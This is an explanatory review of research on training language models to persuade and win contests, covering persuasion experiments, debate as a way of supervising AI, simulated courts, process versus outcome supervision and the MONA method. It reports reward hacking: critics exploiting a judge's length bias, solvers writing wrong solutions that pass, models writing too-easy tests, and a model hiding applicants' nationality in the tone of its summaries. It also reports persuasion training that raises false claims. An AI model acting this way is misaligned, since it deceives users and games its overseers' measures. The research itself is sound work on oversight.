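El and Zou used the design of their sales experiment, described earlier, for three tasks. Models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

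The audience was GPT-4o-mini playing 20 characters, each described in a few sentences. The two published examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Each character read two messages, commented on them and picked one.

El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, each with 8 billion parameters. In one version, the model imitated only the winning messages, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict what all 20 characters said about the two messages. The table shows how often each trained model beat the untrained version on new items, so 50% means no improvement:

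| Task | Model | Imitating winners | Winners plus audience's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| Sales | Llama | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Elections | Qwen | 52.4% | 53.0% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Social media | Qwen | 55.4% | 57.5% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.8% | 52.4% |

To look for harm, El and Zou had GPT-4o answer set questions about every message, such as whether it contained numbers that were missing from the source. They call these questions probes. The share of messages flagged was:

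| Problem | Model | Before training | Imitating winners | Winners plus reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57%) | 1.27% (+40%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6%) | 2.60% (+14%) |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12%) | 29.87% (+12%) |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6%) | 24.97% (+8%) |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22%) | 7.23% (+27%) |
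| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26%) | 6.41% (+26%) |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+6%) | 1.86% (+16%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+27%) | 1.37% (+40%) |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139%) | 4.79% (+189%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−15%) | 5.53% (−29%) |

The share rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons. The exceptions are Llama's social media posts, where disinformation became less common under both methods.

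The paper's abstract makes winning and harm look more closely linked than they are. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different ways of training Llama. Training by imitation alone produced the sales gain and raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%, while training with text feedback produced the 14.0% rise. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures all come from the same trained model.

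A large percentage increase can also amount to only a few messages. The 57% rise in misrepresentation in Qwen's pitches was from about 9 to about 15 out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. Qwen's win rate hardly changed, so the rise didn't bring extra sales either. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the increase in Qwen's posts containing disinformation, from about 17 to 49 with text feedback. El and Zou ran each probe three times, but this shows only how consistently GPT-4o answers, not how much a second training run would differ from the first.

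The labels are broader than they sound. "Disinformation" means any number that is not in the source. One flagged post said a bombing killed 80 people when the article said at least 78, but a correct statistic the model remembered from elsewhere would also count. "Populism" covers phrases such as "take back", which need not be false. El and Zou's own labels agreed with GPT-4o's on 88 of 100 messages (20 messages were sampled for each probe). That sample is too small to reveal an error rate of 1%, which would be as large as Qwen's entire baseline rate of misrepresentation.

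El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populism and misrepresentation again rose in every case, by an average of 19% and 18%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%. Seven of the 20 comparisons showed a decrease. The increases in populist language and misleading sales claims are therefore the more dependable results.

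### Why the audience's reasons did not reduce harm

El and Zou describe text feedback as a kind of process reward, since a customer's comments can show which parts of a pitch worked. Training on text feedback improved win rates slightly more than imitation did, by an average of 4.1 points compared with 3.5. But it did not reduce harm, as the flagged share rose by about one percentage point on average with either method across the ten combinations of model and probe.

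This is unsurprising because the simulated customers chose between two pitches without seeing the original product description. They could say which claims appealed to them but not which were true. One description, of a case for a Garmin watch, did not mention what the case was made of. After imitation training, the model wrote a pitch praising the case's "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it wrote that the case was silicone. A customer who likes silicone has no reason to complain, and the model learns to predict and produce what that customer likes. Reducing such errors would take feedback from someone who compares each claim with the description.

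El and Zou also tested whether the gains carried over to real people. Thirty-eight participants compared pitches for 49 products and preferred those of the Llama model trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%, almost the same as its win rate with the simulated customers. The published significance test treats the 925 choices as independent, which they are not, so the uncertainty is larger than reported. The participants also chose between pitches without spending money. Still, this is reasonable evidence that a model can learn to persuade people by practising on simulated customers. It does not show whether real buyers would notice the false claims, because these participants also had no product description to check them against.

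OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected the election task as unsafe when El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on it, but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

### A reward model for persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained models on the opinions of real people. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models and rated their agreement with a statement on a 0–100 scale before and after the conversation.

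The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a version of GPT-4o as a reward model, which predicted from a partial conversation how much the person's opinion would change. At each turn, the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 possible replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The researchers did not use the reward model to update the persuading model.

This raised the persuasive effect of two open Llama models by 2.3 points. In a later version of the paper, Hackenburg and colleagues give the starting effect as 7.3 points, so the gain was about a third. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. The abstract puts the largest gain from such methods at 51%. Leading commercial models gained an average of only 0.6 points on a base of 9.8.

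A simple calculation shows why the gains could differ so much. Suppose the possible replies at one turn differ in true persuasiveness with standard deviation $\sigma_t$, and the reward model's errors have standard deviation $\sigma_e$. If both follow bell curves, picking the highest-scoring of $n$ replies gains, on average,

$$c_n\,\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2}},$$

where $c_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.63 for 12 replies. If both standard deviations are 1, the gain is 1.15. If the replies vary only half as much while the errors stay the same, it falls to 0.36. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models gained less for this reason, because their replies to the same message are more alike.

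The formula also shows a danger of training against any imperfect judge. When $\sigma_t$ and $\sigma_e$ are equal, half of the winning reply's apparent advantage is the judge's error. Random errors differ from one turn to the next, but if the judge consistently overrates a feature such as length, selection will favour that feature every time.

The researchers also tried imitation, similar to El and Zou's method, by training the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This raised persuasion by only 0.26 points, which could be chance. Some conversations may have ranked highly only because the person was easy to persuade. Unlike imitation, the reward model could also learn from conversations that failed.

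### Persuasion and accuracy

The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims in the Llama models' conversations by 2.2 percentage points, while imitation raised it by 4.9. More generally, conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, but the methods that added claims tended to lower their accuracy. For example, when told to argue with facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

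Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the false claims may be a by-product of persuasion and not its cause. When they told the larger Llama model to make up information, it was no more persuasive, but this test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. Across all their conditions, the number of false claims did not predict persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that bid for contracts. The stronger non-reasoning models won 80% of contests when the instructions did not mention deception and 66% when they allowed it, although permission made the agents deceive more.

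If false claims are only a by-product, a developer could use software to check each candidate reply and discard the inaccurate ones before the reward model chooses, with little loss of persuasiveness. If false claims help to persuade, discarding them will make the model win less often, and a developer who is rewarded for wins will be tempted to stop checking.

Whichever explanation is right, choosing every setting for maximum persuasion would produce many more false statements. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that such a model would shift opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. It would make 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average condition had fewer than 6, with 16% inaccurate. The model would therefore make between six and seven false claims per conversation instead of about one.

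### AI against expert persuaders

A human opponent might be expected to hold such a model in check. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading models with several groups of people, all trying to shift opinion on British policies in text conversations. The models had instructions to provide information but no special training in persuasion:

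| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top tenth of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had competed for an average of nearly nine years in contests that a judge decides, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could earn prizes of up to £1,000. But they persuaded people only about one point more than the best online workers did.

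Forty-three debaters then had two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, and see how much each of those conversations had changed the other person's opinion. These opinion changes were outcome rewards for the debaters, but each debater had only about 20 to learn from. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by one point, which could be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

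Slowing the AI down worked better. When its replies were about 50 words long and took about 90 seconds, similar to the debaters' own, the AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. It also made fewer factual claims, averaging 12 per conversation instead of 37, which suggests that its advantage came largely from how much information it could provide. Courts often limit the length of briefs and speeches, so a model might have less of an advantage there.

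Readers were poor at detecting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated with whether the reader thought the persuader had lied (r = 0.05). Training a model to persuade readers like these would therefore do little to favor true claims over false ones.

The AI's advantage extended to small donations of real money. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with AI raised the average donation by about 21p, and those with professional canvassers raised it by 7p. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A reward measured immediately after a conversation would include all 12.9 points.

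### Training a lone advocate or a debater

A judge usually hears both sides, which may make false claims less rewarding. Debate, a way of supervising AI, relies on this idea. Two copies of a model argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than they do chooses between them. Ideally, each copy exposes flaws in the other's argument that the judge would have missed.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) tested this with reading-comprehension questions. The debaters, versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, could read a short story. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, saw only the passages of the story that they quoted. Each debater's reward was the judge's final confidence in the answer that debater had to defend, whether or not it was correct. For comparison, the researchers trained a lone advocate,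 which had no opponent and defended the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

Both kinds of training made the models more convincing. Debate training also raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, although the judge had no further training and the reward never depended on the correct answer. Training the lone advocate did not improve the judge's accuracy.

The contest formula shows how an opponent can make the difference. Suppose the correct answer has an advantage of 1 in log-odds, and the model learns a trick, such as repeating itself confidently, that works equally well for right and wrong answers. In a debate both sides can use the trick, so it cancels out. With a lone advocate, it makes the judge more likely to accept every answer:

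| Strength of the trick | Judge's accuracy in a debate | Accepts a right answer from a lone advocate | Accepts a wrong one | Judge's accuracy with a lone advocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 50% | 69% |
| 2 | 73% | 95% | 73% | 61% |

A debater can only get ahead of an equally skilled opponent by finding something the opponent cannot match. If the story's best quotation for the right answer is stronger than its best quotation for the wrong one, learning to quote helps the right side more and makes the judge more accurate. Arnesen and colleagues saw signs of this. After training, the debaters' speeches contained almost twice as many quoted words. The lone advocates quoted less, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches repeated material from their first.

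The formula predicts that a lone advocate will eventually make the judge less accurate, but the experiment may have stopped too early to show it. At the start, the judge accepted the advocate's answer only 36% of the time, and training raised this to about 50%. Since half the answers were right, the judge was not yet accepting too many.

Exposing the opponent's mistakes, which is supposed to be the main benefit of debate, seems to have mattered little. The judge was right 68% of the time with a lone advocate and 77% with debaters. It was right 75% of the time when it read speeches by two advocates, one for each answer, who had not seen each other's speeches. Most of the benefit therefore came from having the best evidence for both answers.

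To check whether the models had learned to exploit one judge, Arnesen and colleagues also had a different model, GPT-4o, judge successive versions from the training run. Win rates under the two judges correlated at 0.98 for debaters but 0.51 for lone advocates, which suggests that the advocates had partly learned what appealed to the judge they trained with. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether such gains hold under a different judge, although both judges were OpenAI models and may share some weaknesses.

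### When the critic exploits the judge

Arnesen and colleagues gave both debaters the same kind of task. In later experiments, one copy of the model solves a problem and another criticises the solution, so a trick may help only one of them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles on hard maths problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution by voting eight times on whether it was correct. If six votes were favourable, the solver got 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

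Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Researchers call this reward hacking. With a critic, the judge's votes remained a good guide to correctness for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak:

| Training signal | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
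| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. The lasting benefit is more useful than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key would not know when accuracy had peaked and training should stop. Some of the delay in reward hacking may have come from slower training, though, because the debate version used a learning rate four times lower and only about half of its training examples were solutions.

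This success depended on a word limit. In early trials without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards length. The researchers set the limit at 50 to 150 words, depending on the experiment, and note that it can also stop a critic from explaining a real error properly. They think debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

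Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and co-authors in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms. They note a key difference, which is that Wells's model could already solve most of its problems before training. They think this led Wells's team to weaken the model by limiting the length of its reasoning.

An opposing debater helps only if the judge learns something from the exchange. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do, without training the debaters, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific developments, such as mirror life, to non-experts. Roughly half the people began with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41% to 58%, compared with about 50%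 after reading a lone advocate. Even after the debate, they did only modestly better than chance, and the percentages imply fewer than 100 people in each group.

AI judges benefited less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues cite work by Elasky and co-authors in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four kinds of oversight in which every method worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger, although debate did best for a given gap in strength.

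A developer who replaces a human judge with a cheaper model can't assume that debate will still help. Using several judges may help if they are people. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, a vote weighted by each person's confidence raised groups' accuracy from 46% to 65%. No way of combining AI judges produced a significant improvement, even with more judges.

### Lawyers in simulated courts

Reading-comprehension debates have a correct answer against which to check the judge, but litigation, which simulated courts resemble more closely, usually doesn't. The survey *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) traces simulated courts to systems such as AgentCourt, in which language models play opposing lawyers and learn from their arguments. Most of this research aims to predict judgments rather than win cases. For example, Zhang, Li and colleagues used simulated trials to improve predictions of prison terms,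 probation and fines (*Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System*, 2025). Legal experts rated the simulated participants above the real judges and lawyers in many situations, but a high rating doesn't show that a simulated lawyer would win in court.

*ASP2LJ* (2025) describes lawyer models that learn by arguing invented Chinese cases. Their reward comes from GPT-4o's score for each argument, not from the verdict. The score is out of 15, with up to 5 points each for citing the law, logic and depth of analysis. Training then makes a small Qwen model more likely to write arguments like the highest-scoring ones and less likely to write arguments like the lowest-scoring ones. Comparing arguments within the same case avoids rewarding a lawyer for an easy case, but the training still rewards whatever kind of argument GPT-4o scores highly.

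The scores rose over repeated rounds of training, levelled off and then dipped in the third round, although they stayed above the untrained model's. GPT-4o also gave the scores used to measure progress, so they can't show whether another reader would prefer the trained lawyers' arguments.

A better test in the same paper measures whether the arguments help a separate Qwen model predict what real courts decided. For rare cases, the model identified the right criminal charge 85.0% of the time with arguments from trained AI lawyers, 82.3% with arguments from untrained ones and 79.8% with no arguments. These results are encouraging because they are checked against real judgments rather than scored by GPT-4o. But the test set has only 120 cases, including civil ones, so the 2.7-point gain from training amounts to about three cases at most.

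Badhe (2025), in *LegalSim*, rewarded results more directly. The trained policy is a very small neural network, not a language model, and it chooses from 13 possible moves, such as requesting documents, asking for sanctions or offering to settle. Each judge is a set of probabilities. The permissive judge grants 65% of motions and rarely punishes lawyers, while the strict one grants 35% and punishes them often.

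The policy earned a bonus of 5 points for winning and 0.2 points for every unit of extra burden it put on the other side, so adding 25 units of burden earned as much as winning the case. Badhe describes sequences in which one side keeps asking for documents and offering to settle, each time staying below the level that would bring a penalty. Training does not seem to be the main cause of such tactics. On a scale that measures them, the trained policy scored about 1, untrained GPT-4o about 11, and a set of hand-written rules about 24.

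The trained policy had practised only against the hand-written rules, and its results depend heavily on the opponent:

| Policy | Win rate | Bradley–Terry rating |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 74% | −98 |
| GPT-4o guided by a learned choice of tactic | 57% | 100 |
| GPT-4o alone | 43% | 96 |
| Hand-written rules | 25% | −98 |

The trained network has by far the highest win rate, but its rating is no better than that of the rules it trained against. The ratings come from a league in which every policy played every other, and there the network had an advantage only over those rules. Badhe also ran selected pairings outside the league, so the high win rate probably reflects weaker opponents, and a developer who chose a policy by wins alone would choose the wrong one.

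Badhe reports that the four policies ranked the same by win rate before both judges, but this does not test whether the ranking would hold with a new judge, because the network was trained with both. A fairer test would use a judge not used in training, such as one who grants most motions but also punishes lawyers often. This would test whether the network had learned more than how to handle two particular judges.

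## Rewarding the steps instead of the result

In Badhe's simulated court, the policy's reward depended on how whole cases went. A developer could instead reward each move separately, regardless of who wins the case. Researchers use the term "process-based supervision" for several ways of doing this, and in one of them the reward still depends on the opponent and the judge.

### Three ways to score one question

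Suppose one driver sues another over a crash at a traffic light. A language model acting as the plaintiff's lawyer cross-examines an eyewitness and asks whether the witness told the police that the light was green.

A developer could score the question by how much it changes the chance of winning. In mathematics, this usually means having a model finish a solution many times from the same line and counting the right answers. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists four systems that estimate step labels this way. *AutoPSV* (2024) instead trains a model on final results, uses it to estimate the chance of success after each step, and looks for steps where the estimate drops.

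For the cross-examination, the developer would simulate the rest of the trial, much as negotiation researchers simulated what follows a single reply. Suppose a question raises the chance of winning by 12 percentage points if the other side has not prepared the witness, but lowers it by 6 if they have, because the witness then gives a good explanation. The question scores +3 on average if half of all opponents prepare their witnesses, but −2.4 if four-fifths do. The score also depends on who decides the case, because a misleading question scores well before a jury that doesn't notice the trick. This method helps with credit assignment, but it still uses an outcome reward, which it divides among the steps.

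Another option is to use an overseer's approval as the reward. An experienced trial lawyer reads the transcript up to the question and rates the question before seeing the answer, so neither the answer nor the verdict can affect the rating. But a lawyer who likes to confront witnesses early might give a question nine out of ten, while one who prefers to save contradictions for the closing speech might give the same question four. The policy will learn the rater's preferences, and it will also learn the rater's mistakes if the rater is as wrong about juries as the campaign professionals were about voters.

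A program could also check the question against rules, such as whether the police report contains the statement or whether the judge has excluded it as evidence. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) describes a similar checker for questions about financial reports. It verifies the arithmetic and the origin of each citation without knowing the right answer, although it runs while the model is answering, not during training. The opponent, the judge and the overseer's taste don't affect such checks. But a question to the witness about the weather would also pass, and a policy rewarded only for passing could learn to ask only safe, useless questions.

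Approving or checking each step also takes more work than recording a verdict. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of a compliance assistant that reaches a regulatory verdict in 12 steps of legal reasoning. Training it on steps requires 12 labels per case, compared with one for training on results.

### The argument for supervising process

Stuhlmüller and Byun made the best-known case for process-based supervision in a 2022 post for Ought, which built the AI research assistant Elicit. They wanted developers to divide a task into parts that people understand and to supervise each part directly.

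Their argument starts from the premise that results are scarce. A developer can quickly find out whether a model persuades people in short conversations, but might wait decades to learn whether a long-range forecast or a policy was right. Lawsuits and elections fall in between. Their results arrive slowly and in small numbers, so the premise holds fairly well for contests.

The argument also requires that people can break a long task into short ones and judge each separately. Stuhlmüller and Byun give the example of a literature review, where a reader can check whether each study was a randomised trial and whether its participants resemble the people of interest. Much of a legal brief divides the same way. A cross-examination is harder to divide, because a question may make sense only as preparation for the closing speech.

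The safety argument is that any measure of results differs from what people want, so more capable systems will find ways to score well without doing well. These could eventually include tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. Stuhlmüller and Byun think developers may avoid this if they understand what each part of a system is for and why it should do that job. The persuasion experiments support the claim that systems learn to exploit measures of results, at least in a mild form. It is less certain that understanding each part would prevent this, because a policy can also learn to exploit an overseer's approval.

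Uesato and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's written reasoning need not match the computation that produces its answer. A lawyer model could write a sensible reason for asking a question but ask it for a different one. They reply, in part, that if a user rates each action separately, an action earns nothing extra for making the user easier to please later. Training therefore does not reinforce the action for that effect, even if nobody can see the model's real reasons.

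Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that the choice is urgent because it is hard to reverse. Training a whole system on one measure usually improves that measure, but the system's parts lose their separate meanings. They concede that the pull toward outcome-based training is stronger and that it won out in image recognition and language processing. One commenter doubted that process-based systems could resist that pull, since the people running them would be under strong pressure to optimise for results. Another replied that those people also have to worry about a system failing in unfamiliar conditions when nobody knows how it works. A law firm would face both pressures, because its clients pay it to win but a judge may punish it for an invented citation.

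The post also suggests a compromise, using the example of a business adviser. The system imitates decisions that look good to a supervisor in advance, and uses predicted long-term results only to choose between options that look about equally good. In the traffic-light trial, a lawyer could approve five questions and the system could pick the one with the best predicted verdict. This would still favour whatever works on the current opponents and juries, but only among questions the lawyer considered acceptable.

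### What the mathematics experiments found

The best-known controlled comparisons of the two approaches date from 2022 and 2023 and used mathematics problems. Uesato and colleagues trained one set of models to imitate human-written solutions, which they count as process-based. They trained another set only on whether the final answer was right. Each model made 96 attempts at a problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model trained on final results then chose one:

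| Training | Chosen by | Wrong answers | Right answers with flawed working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

Training on final answers produced almost as many right answers and needed only a few words of human input per problem instead of a full solution, but it left more mistakes in the working. One model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right answer. The figures for flawed working are rough because they come from 200 problems per model and the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if only mistakes found by both raters counted, and 31.7% if one rater was enough.

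A reward model trained only on final answers was also good at judging steps. It agreed with human labels for the steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model found it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer. When they used this reward model to train a policy as well as to choose among its solutions, the share of right answers with flawed working fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

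*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a larger advantage for step labels on harder problems. The researchers trained a reward model on human labels for 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. When the reward model chose among many solutions written by a version of GPT-4, it chose a correct one for 78.2% of test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

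Those two reward models had learned from different solutions, so for a fairer test the researchers trained smaller ones on identical solutions. They used the large step-trained model in place of human labellers. Step labels still did better than result labels at every amount of data. However, Lightman and colleagues tested only how well reward models choose between finished solutions. They did not use the reward models to train a policy, which could have learned to exploit their errors.

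*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek later trained a reasoning model with rewards only for correct final answers and a required format. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored results or steps, because policies exploited them in large-scale training. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company had tried scoring steps early on but found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether one was correct. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) adds that reward models trained on steps typically fail on problems harder than those in the standard collections.

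DeepSeek did use one simple reward for the reasoning itself. The first version of its model mixed English and Chinese, so the company rewarded the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

### Why mathematics is a poor guide to contests

A mathematics problem has the same answer key for everyone, with no opponent and no judge to persuade. Mistakes in the working usually lead to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers also largely rewards sound steps. Uesato and colleagues warn that this connection is weaker in other domains, where, for example, manipulating users can raise the satisfaction they report. If trained on verdicts, the reward model that learned to recognise sound steps from final answers might learn to recognise steps that please juries.

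Steps also combine differently in a trial than in a proof. Lightman and colleagues multiply the probabilities that each step is correct to score a solution, so a solution with ten steps at 95% each scores 60%, and one with fifty scores 8%. This makes sense for a proof, where one mistake can ruin the answer, but a lawyer can ask several bad questions and still win. A policy trained on such a score would learn to say as little as possible, because each added step lowers the score.

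DeepSeek's treatment of tasks without an answer key is more relevant to contests. It used reward models trained on preferences for those tasks, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer use could lead the policy to exploit the reward models.

The contest experiments described earlier, such as the share-trading study that also scored reasoning, only partly test the alternatives. None compared rewarding each step an expert approves with rewarding wins in the same contests, so they don't show which would produce the better lawyer or negotiator.

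### When results alone are enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the horizon (the number of steps). This challenges the idea that learning from results requires much more data.

Their method looks for a value for each step such that the values add up to the recorded results. Suppose clients win 10% of cases when the lawyer neither questions the witness before trial nor hires an expert. They win 40% with only the early questioning, 30% with only the expert, and 60% with both. The questioning is worth 30 percentage points and the expert 20, although nobody scored either step.

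In longer cases, the estimated values could be too high early on and too low later, with the errors cancelling in the total. The proof shows that these errors can't be large if many cases pass through the same intermediate positions. Cases that reach a position by different routes also continue in different ways, so later errors would not always cancel an early error that varied with the route.

For a policy $\pi$, let $J(\pi)$ be its true average result and $\hat J(\pi)$ the result predicted from the estimated step values. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor,

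$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)|\lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

$H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of recorded cases and $|\mathcal R|$ the number of candidate sets of step values. $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the new policy reaches a position and makes a particular move there more often than the policy that produced the records. If cases were four times as long, a developer would need 64 times as many cases to keep the same guarantee. That growth is polynomial, but few law firms could supply that many cases. The formula is an upper limit, so the real requirement may grow more slowly.

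The proof assumes that a position contains everything relevant to what happens next. Court records don't meet this condition. If lawyers mostly hire experts for strong cases, and the records don't show which cases were strong, then some of the expert's 20 points come from the strength of the cases.

Including the whole transcript in the position would capture more, but it would make coverage far worse. Suppose the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make a certain move at each of 20 stages. $C$ is 2 if the position is just the stage of the case, but $2^{20}$, or more than a million, if it is the full history. Jia and colleagues note that this happens when a language model's position is all the text so far. Step labels would not solve the problem, because learning from them depends on the same coverage.

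Adaptive opponents also violate the assumption that all the cases are independent and come from one policy in an unchanging environment. The true step values must also be among the candidates, which nobody could verify for a jury. Luck in the verdict is less of a problem. The original proof assumes fixed rewards, but *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for random rewards when the learner gathers its own data as it trains. The paper also constructs two-step problems in which learning from results alone takes far more attempts. The number needed grows exponentially with $d$, the number of features that determine the reward, but only roughly as $d^2$ when the learner sees a reward for each step.

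Even where all the assumptions hold, the theorem compares two ways of learning the same target. Its process supervision shows how much each step truly contributed to the result, whereas a lawyer gives an opinion of the step. The theorem is therefore a reason for developers not to pay for step scores that merely divide up the result. Approval and rule checks still have a use, since they can penalise a misleading question that wins.

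Jia and colleagues also prove that some ways of dividing up the result are safer than others. Suppose a three-step case starts with a 50% chance of winning. A cautious plan raises the chance to 60% and keeps it there. A bold plan lowers it to 30% for two steps and then raises it to 90%. If the reward after each step is the current chance of winning, the cautious plan earns 180 points and the bold one 150, so the policy learns the worse plan. If the reward is the change in that chance, the cautious plan earns 10 and the bold one 40.

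### Rewarding foresight

Scoring steps does not by itself stop a policy from planning to exploit the final result, because ordinary reinforcement learning also credits each step with the rewards that come after it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that credit. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. If $r_t$ is the immediate reward for step $t$ and $f_t$ is an overseer's rating of how useful the step will be later, the two methods credit the step with

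$$\text{ordinary: } r_t+r_{t+1}+\dots+r_T,\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t+f_t.$$

The overseer must rate each step without seeing what it led to. The policy can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer in advance.

The Google DeepMind researchers tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on two tasks with two steps each. In the first, the model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded when the program passed those tests. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy. It earned a higher measured reward than the model trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on better tests that it had not written.

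In the second task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. With MONA, its score was about the highest possible without using nationality. Both methods gave the same rewards for each step and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

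In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's rating of the summary with the result of passing it to a fixed copy of the decision-maker. The model went back to hiding nationality in the tone, because that influenced the copy's decisions. A developer who scores cross-examination questions by the verdicts of a simulated jury could similarly teach the policy to exploit that jury, even if the question gets no credit for later rewards.

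These experiments show that the method can work, but they were small and artificial. For example, the researchers told the coding model that it was a bad programmer so that it would have room to improve. In a third test, a simple grid world, an agent could block a camera and collect the same reward twice. MONA prevented this. But when the overseer's ratings were less accurate, training had to count more of the agent's later rewards for it to do the task well, and this made cheating more likely.

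MONA doesn't prevent a policy from exploiting the overseer within a single step, for instance with a persuasive but false explanation. Farquhar and colleagues also cite Ngo's warning that a model may have goals of its own and could pursue them even if training doesn't reward them.

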